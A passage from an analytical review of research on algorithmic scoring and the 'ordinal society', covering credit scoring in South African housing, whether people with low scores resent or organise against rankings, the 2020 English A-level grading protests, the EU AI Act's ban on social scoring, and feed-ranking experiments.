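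Julien Migozzi, a geographer at Oxford, has applied Fourcade and Healy's theory to housing in South Africa. He went to Cape Town in 2015 to study house prices and segregation. In *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism?*, Migozzi (2025) recalls that estate agents and bankers kept bringing up credit scores, and that he found Fourcade and Healy's work only when he looked for an explanation. This makes his research a better test of the theory than if he had set out to confirm it.

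Under apartheid, the law assigned people to neighbourhoods by race and barred most Black people from owning homes in cities until the 1980s. Migozzi (2024), in *The good, the bad and the tenant*, examined what replaced those rules in the rental market. He interviewed 71 people, including estate agents, developers, lenders and credit bureau staff, and combined the interviews with census data and records of 900,000 property sales. All the rental agents he spoke to screened tenants through TPN, PayProp or both. These companies combine credit records with rent payment histories. A manager at one property investment trust rejected anyone with a score under 622.

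South African law forbids racial discrimination, and the scoring formulas nominally ignore race. But an engineer at a credit bureau told Migozzi that scores could take account of a person's suburb, and Cape Town's suburbs are still segregated. In 2011 white households made up 15% of the city's population but more than 60% of residents in areas once reserved for white people. Migozzi also reports that 67% of over-indebted consumers are Black African, and takes this to show that they are over-represented among low scorers. The figure can't show that by itself, because about four-fifths of South Africans are Black African. It would need to be compared with the Black African share of everyone who has credit.

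Migozzi (2025), in *Scoring High, Paying Up, Gating In*, studied people buying homes in Blue Downs, a suburb of Cape Town where developers have built gated estates. The study drew on 103 interviews from 2014 to 2024 and the same sales records. One lender required a score of at least 575 for a loan of 70% of the price, and 600 for the full-price loans it offered on affordable housing. At one estate in 2018, sales agents themselves turned down eight in ten applications because of poor credit. By 2024, agents at another estate were using a phone app that rated a client green, amber or red within three minutes and did not show them the score. The agents went ahead only with green and amber clients.

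Access to housing depended on money as well as credit scores. In 2022, 97% of South African mortgages went to people earning more than 15,000 rand a month, which put them in the top fifth of the population. Poor families could not afford a house even with a perfect credit record, while rich buyers could often make up for a bad record with a larger deposit. Scores mattered most to those in between, whom Migozzi calls a "filtered class". He argues that a credit score works as eigencapital for them. The score also affected their later wealth, because houses inside the gates gained more value than those nearby.

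These findings show that strong forms of scoring exist in a middle-income country well outside the United States, though they aren't evidence about Mexico or Argentina. They also bear on Chorev's question. Much, but not all, of the sorting follows apartheid's racial divisions. One developer described a Black magistrate who earned 60,000 rand a month but could not get a mortgage because of an unpaid account at a clothing shop. Her score separated her from other people of her class and income. Krippner's caution also applies, because the ranking had its effect together with prices and wages.

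The evidence is weaker on how people see themselves. Estate agents sorted clients into "good" and "bad", but one sales manager thought only half of her clients knew about their scores. Migozzi mostly interviewed professionals, and he says households' views fell outside his study. He also didn't compare similar applicants who had different scores, so he can't say how many would have got a home without the scoring.

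### Is the wrong in the ranking or in the inequality?

Viljoen found most of the book persuasive but could not tell what Fourcade and Healy think is wrong with an ordinal society. They end by saying that life in it "may well be unbearable". She asked whether the trouble lies in the "rationalization", meaning the systematic ranking, or the "stratification", meaning the inequality that comes with it.

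Some people on a dating app attract more interest than others, and Viljoen hesitates to say that anyone has a right to be equally desired. Ranking users may spoil the romance without being unjust. A digital system that reproduces racial inequality is unjust, but for the same reason a paper system would be.

Her question matters because the answers call for different remedies. If measurement itself does the harm, governments should do less of it too. Viljoen resists this conclusion because she thinks only the state is big enough to restrain the technology companies, and it can't do so without collecting information. Chorev gives India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, as an example of measurement that helps, because it allowed people who previously had no documents to receive welfare benefits.

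Fourcade and Healy come close to an answer in *Keeping score*, although they were not replying to Viljoen. They write that whether a category frees or oppresses people depends on the algorithm's design and its users' aims. On this view, scoring is not wrong in itself. But they don't say which purposes are acceptable or which inequalities are unjust, and a lawmaker would need to know both.

Both affordability and credit scoring keep people from buying houses in Blue Downs. If the banks stopped using credit scores, most South African families still could not afford a house there without higher incomes or cheaper housing. The magistrate had the income, but she needed a lender who would look at why she had not paid the shop.

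## Resentment and political backlash, from Young's prediction to 2026

People who do badly in a ranking may get angry, blame themselves or ignore it. Fourcade, Healy and their critics make three claims about the political effects. The oldest is that the losers resent the ranking and eventually revolt. Another is that scoring makes organised opposition difficult. The newest, from 2025, is that ranking systems help populist and authoritarian leaders. Any of these could be true without the others, and people who resent a ranking but can't organise may stop voting.

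### Do the losers resent the ranking?

In his 1958 satire, Young predicted a revolt but saw an obstacle to it: the cleverest working-class children rise out of their class, so the people left at the bottom have grievances but few leaders. The revolt becomes serious only when dissident women from the elite take it up. The complacent narrator expects it to fail but, according to a closing footnote, died in it. By 2001 Young was describing withdrawal more than revolt. He wrote that educational selection had deprived Britain's working class of its natural leaders, and that many people no longer bothered to vote.

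In her 2021 article, Fourcade connected Young's prediction to current voting patterns. She wrote that education has arguably become the main dividing line in the politics of rich countries, partly displacing income. She cited the French economist Thomas Piketty, who compared elections from 1950 to 1970 with those from 1980 to 2000. In both the United States and France, the most educated tenth of voters moved from the right to the left, while the other nine-tenths moved the opposite way.

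These figures are about schooling and credentials, and they stop before most of the digital scoring that Fourcade describes. They also don't measure resentment. Parties changed their programmes over those decades, and nine-tenths of the electorate includes many people who did well in life. To extend the finding to scores, researchers would have to compare the votes of people with the same education and income but different credit scores. Fourcade did not claim to have shown this, and in her reply to the commentaries she called the politics of ordinal citizenship "still embryonic" and its future "uncertain".

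Barnard and Fourcade (2021), in *Das Unbehagen an der Ordinalisierung*, described a different revolt, which they called "cardinal" because it appeals to numbers. Populists in countries such as Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela claim to speak for one people against an elite, and treat a majority of votes as the only source of legitimacy. Barnard and Fourcade argue that ranking people individually breaks up large groups and so threatens anyone whose power depends on the size of their group. The rebels in this account belong to a majority and may have good scores. Barnard and Fourcade don't compare these countries with others where populists have done badly, so the examples illustrate the idea but don't test it.

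Fabien Accominotti, a sociologist who commented on Fourcade's lecture, gave a reason to expect acceptance instead. In Fourcade's summary of his view, the mere existence of scores matters most, because it gets people used to seeing society as something one can arrange from top to bottom. They then struggle to imagine a community of equals.

Accominotti and Daniel Tadmon had already run a related experiment, reported in *How the Reification of Merit Breeds Inequality* (2020). Participants divided a year-end bonus among employees after reading their performance reviews. Some saw only written comments, and others also saw a rating. The ratings widened the gap between the bonuses of the best and worst performers by about 20%, although both groups were judging the same performance. Fourcade cites the experiment as evidence that measures strengthen the belief that people deserve their positions.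 But the participants had no low ratings of their own, so the experiment can't show how people with low ratings feel.

Research on Chinese social credit looks more directly at the people a system affects. Soysal reports that Xin Yuan Wang, an ethnographer working in Shanghai, found indifference and even approval among the people Wang studied. They knew how much data the system would collect, and saw it mainly as a way to decide whom to trust in a country where many people fear fraud and unsafe food. But the system was still new, and few of them can have had much experience of being disadvantaged by it.

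Surveys found approval on a larger scale. For *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019), Genia Kostka questioned 2,209 internet users in 2018. About 80% approved of social credit and only 1% disapproved. Approval was strongest among wealthier, better-educated and urban people, who had the least to fear from it. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports an experiment with 750 college students, whose support fell when researchers told them that the government could use the system for repression. Some of the approval therefore depended on what people had heard, and some respondents may have hidden their doubts from the researchers.

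Someone may think it right to rank people and still be furious about their own rank. Such a person is more likely to appeal for a better score than to campaign against scoring.

### Why people with low scores seldom organise

In her 2021 article, Fourcade suggested that people in the same risk band would find solidarity harder to achieve. Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman made the fullest case for this view in *The Person of the Category* (2022), which compared American car insurance with consumer credit.

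One insurer's price table had 161 cells. A typical cell contained unmarried women of 20 who had taken driver training and drove for pleasure. Everyone in a cell paid the same rate, and its members could recognise one another from ordinary life. A lender instead gives each applicant points for many separate attributes and adds them up. Two people may both score 627 and get the same answer from the bank, one because of a short credit history and the other because of missed payments.

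Krippner and Hirschman found that conflict over sex discrimination went on for years in insurance but faded in credit soon after lenders adopted scoring in the mid-1970s. The National Organization for Women sued car insurers in Pennsylvania and lost, but the state's regulators later banned pricing by sex. The organisation dropped a plan for legal action over credit because the problem had "slipped from view".

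The 1974 ban on sex discrimination in lending is an obvious rival explanation. Krippner and Hirschman reject it, arguing that scoring let discrimination continue by other means, as feminists at the time understood. But federal law governs credit, while insurance falls mostly under state law, so campaigners also faced different opponents and different rules. A comparison of two industries can't separate these causes.

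Brubaker and colleagues published an exchange about the article on 30 December 2025, in which Fourcade and Healy largely agreed that scores are harder to rally around than familiar identities but denied that anyone can tell in advance which categories will come to matter. Lenders simplify scores into labels such as "prime" and "subprime", and people can identify with a label. Fourcade and Healy thought the obstacle was the constant flow of data about behaviour, which makes each result look like a person's own doing. Krippner and Hirschman conceded that being refused credit is a shared experience and that subprime borrowers might mobilise, but still thought it less likely because the group exists only through the lender's formula.

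One of Fourcade and Healy's own cases fits Krippner and Hirschman's view better. In 2016 ProPublica showed that landlords advertising on Facebook could choose their audience by "ethnic affinity", which the company inferred from behaviour such as the music people liked. Civil rights groups took legal action, and in 2019 Facebook settled and removed the option from housing advertisements. Although Facebook derived the category from data, the campaigners had organised around race long before the company existed.

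Fourcade and Healy also mention an objection that people with different scores can share. Many Americans, including insurance regulators, dislike the use of credit scores to price car insurance, even though the scores predict claims. They think a driver's premium should depend on driving. People with no common identity can object in this way if they agree about which facts are relevant. Such an objection may even increase surveillance, since the obvious alternative is a device that records how people drive.

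Chorev doubted the broader claim in *The Ordinal Society* that digital life splits people into ever smaller identities. She pointed to Black Lives Matter, which began with the experiences of African Americans but welcomed others, and to Jewish activists in the Palestinian solidarity movement. She also named QAnon, whose followers share a conspiracy theory, and incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. Fourcade and Healy's reply did not address these examples. The examples show that people can still form large movements online, some across group boundaries. But none is a movement of people with low scores, so they are not evidence against Krippner and Hirschman's narrower claim.

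### Successful campaigns against scoring

In *Tales of light and darkness*, Fourcade and Healy (2025) accept that people often contest particular scoring systems and sometimes get rid of them. But they expect a general challenge to scoring to fail, because scoring is everywhere and each person is busy with their own position. A victory over one system can show what makes opposition possible, but it can't refute their prediction.

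Teachers in Houston, Texas, won one such victory. The school district used a secret formula to award bonuses and penalise teachers it judged weak. Barnard and Fourcade report that the local union sued, and the judge agreed that secret algorithms were incompatible with the rule of law. The district scored teachers individually, as lenders score borrowers, but the teachers already had a union and a common employer.

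School pupils in England defeated a grading formula in 2020 without a union. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated each pupil's A-level grade and ranked the pupils in every subject, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a formula to adjust the grades to fit each school's past results. On 13 August, nearly 40% of grades came out below the teachers' estimates. Pupils protested in London, some of them chanting against the algorithm, and four days later the government agreed to use the teachers' grades where they were higher.

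This counts against any strong version of the claim that individual scoring prevents collective action. But the circumstances were unusual. One public body had applied one known formula to a whole year group, everyone got their results on the same morning, and pupils could compare those results with a teacher's judgment. Borrowers, by contrast, learn of refusals at different times, from different lenders, and seldom know what a fairer score would have been. The pupils also wanted better grades rather than an end to grading, so they were not rejecting ranking itself.

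Some campaigns have defended rankings. Fourcade describes how the College Board, which runs the SAT college admissions test, proposed adding points for "adversity" but withdrew the plan after an outcry. The Board instead gave colleges information about each applicant's surroundings. In 2019 a proposal to abolish the entrance exam for New York City's elite high schools failed in the state legislature, although many people thought the exam racially unfair. Supporters and opponents of such changes disagree about whether institutions should take social differences into account.

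A precise number can also make a policy easier to attack. The University of Michigan once gave minority applicants extra points on the same scale as their grades. Barnard and Fourcade observe that this let opponents directly compare how much race and academic work counted. In 2003 the Supreme Court rejected the points but allowed the university to consider race as part of an overall judgment. Keeping scores secret may therefore prevent more opposition than scoring itself does.

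The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 bans AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment that is either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. The European Commission proposed a ban on such scoring by public authorities in 2021, and legislators extended it to companies. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and remained in force in 2026. Ordinary credit scoring is still legal, though the Act classes it as high-risk and sets extra rules for it.

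The ban suggests that low scorers don't have to organise before a government will act for them. Fourcade and Healy discuss the Act's right to an explanation rather than the ban, and they call this kind of regulation "bureaucratic and obscure" but still real politics. The ban leaves most of the ordinal society in place because it still allows scoring that uses data in the setting they came from, as when a bank judges borrowers by their repayments.

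### Do ranking systems help authoritarian leaders?

The newest claim began as a question in January 2025, as Donald Trump returned to the presidency with Elon Musk's support. Migozzi asked whether the American version of the ordinal society was "the ideal breeding ground" for fascism. He used the historian Robert Paxton's definition of fascism as a mass movement obsessed with its community's decline or humiliation, whose militants cooperate with traditional elites, abandon democratic liberties and use violence to purify and expand the nation.

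Migozzi saw resemblances in personalised news feeds that replace facts with emotions, in very wealthy technology leaders who present themselves as visionaries, and in political projects that promised to purge "illegal aliens" or take Greenland. He also proposed a motive, the "will to follow", which is the comfort and pride people get from following someone rich or successful. These resemblances are weak evidence of a cause, though, and Migozzi doesn't show that ranking produced the militants or the violence in Paxton's definition.

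Fourcade and Healy thought he was right to ask. They wrote that the future "may be darker" than they had imagined a year earlier, and that the concentration of power in these systems "may facilitate" personal, authoritarian rule.

The process starts with distrust of experts. People who search for answers themselves tend to find material that suits what they already believe. They drift away from newspapers, universities and other traditional authorities, and become attached to ideas that make them feel good about who they are. Influencers then offer what feels like a direct relationship with each follower. Brubaker argued in *Hyperconnectivity and Its Discontents* (2022) that such ties support populism, because a populist leader also claims to speak to the people without intermediaries.

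Rich men can take control of this arrangement. Fourcade and Healy call them self-organization men, a name that recalls *The Organization Man*, William Whyte's 1956 book about loyal company employees. Self-organization men see themselves as sovereign and have enough money to change the rules by which other people are ranked. They finance elections, lobby or capture governments, and buy media companies, including social media. Ordinary users, meanwhile, pay subscriptions to make themselves more visible.

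Parts of this explanation do not depend on ranking. Pardo-Guerra dates the decline of expert authority to before the modern web, citing the cancellation of the American supercollider in 1993 and federal research funding that had stagnated since the late 1980s. Fourcade and Healy acknowledge that rich men owned newspapers and backed politicians long before platforms existed. Platforms are new in that a formula determines whose posts people see, and the owner can change that formula for everyone at once.

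Good evidence would have to isolate the ranking formula's effect. An authoritarian leader's large online following would not be enough, since popular leaders attract followers anyway. Researchers could look for a case in which a platform's owner changed the formula to favour a leader, then check whether users who got the new version became more supportive of that leader than similar users who did not. They could also test whether distrust of experts rose first among people who used ranked feeds most.

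Experiments on social media feeds have given mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones for three months around the 2020 American election, and found no significant change in polarisation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) changed how often X users saw hostile and antidemocratic posts. Within ten days, users' feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Feed ranking can therefore affect political feeling, at least slightly, but neither experiment tested support for an authoritarian leader.

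### Calls for remedies and resistance

Migozzi's essay appeared in the *Journal of Cultural Economy* with three other reviews, two of which asked how people should respond to algorithmic ranking. Fourcade and Healy report that the sociologist Michelle Jackson saw a choice between reform, in which people use the systems to manage their own weaknesses, and revolt, in which they change who owns the data and algorithms and share out the profits. Hatim Rahman, who studies how online work platforms control freelancers, wanted to hear more about how ranking tools could benefit individuals and marginalised groups.

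Fourcade and Healy declined to propose policies so that they could concentrate on explaining how scoring persuades people that others deserve what they get. They also see practical difficulties. People enjoy these services and joined them willingly, so there is no simple oppressor to overthrow. Fourcade and Healy also ask whether a government can ban something that people badly want, a question they take from the third reviewer, Juan del Nido, who had studied the conflict between taxis and Uber in Buenos Aires. Many systems also steer behaviour through their design rather than by persuasion, which leaves opponents with no argument to answer.

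This explains why reform is hard, but some remedies have better prospects than others. England's pupils got a formula withdrawn in four days, and people who enjoy a service may still want a different owner or stricter rules. In Fourcade and Healy's account, the system was not inevitable, and the key moment was when web companies turned to advertising.

In 2021 Fourcade had been more willing to name universal public goods as an alternative, and she thought them easier to run than many small meritocracies. A public library, for example, lends books to someone who is bankrupt on the same terms as anyone else. By 2025 she and Healy thought American policymakers found a public search engine or language model "simply inconceivable", even though public money had helped to build the internet.
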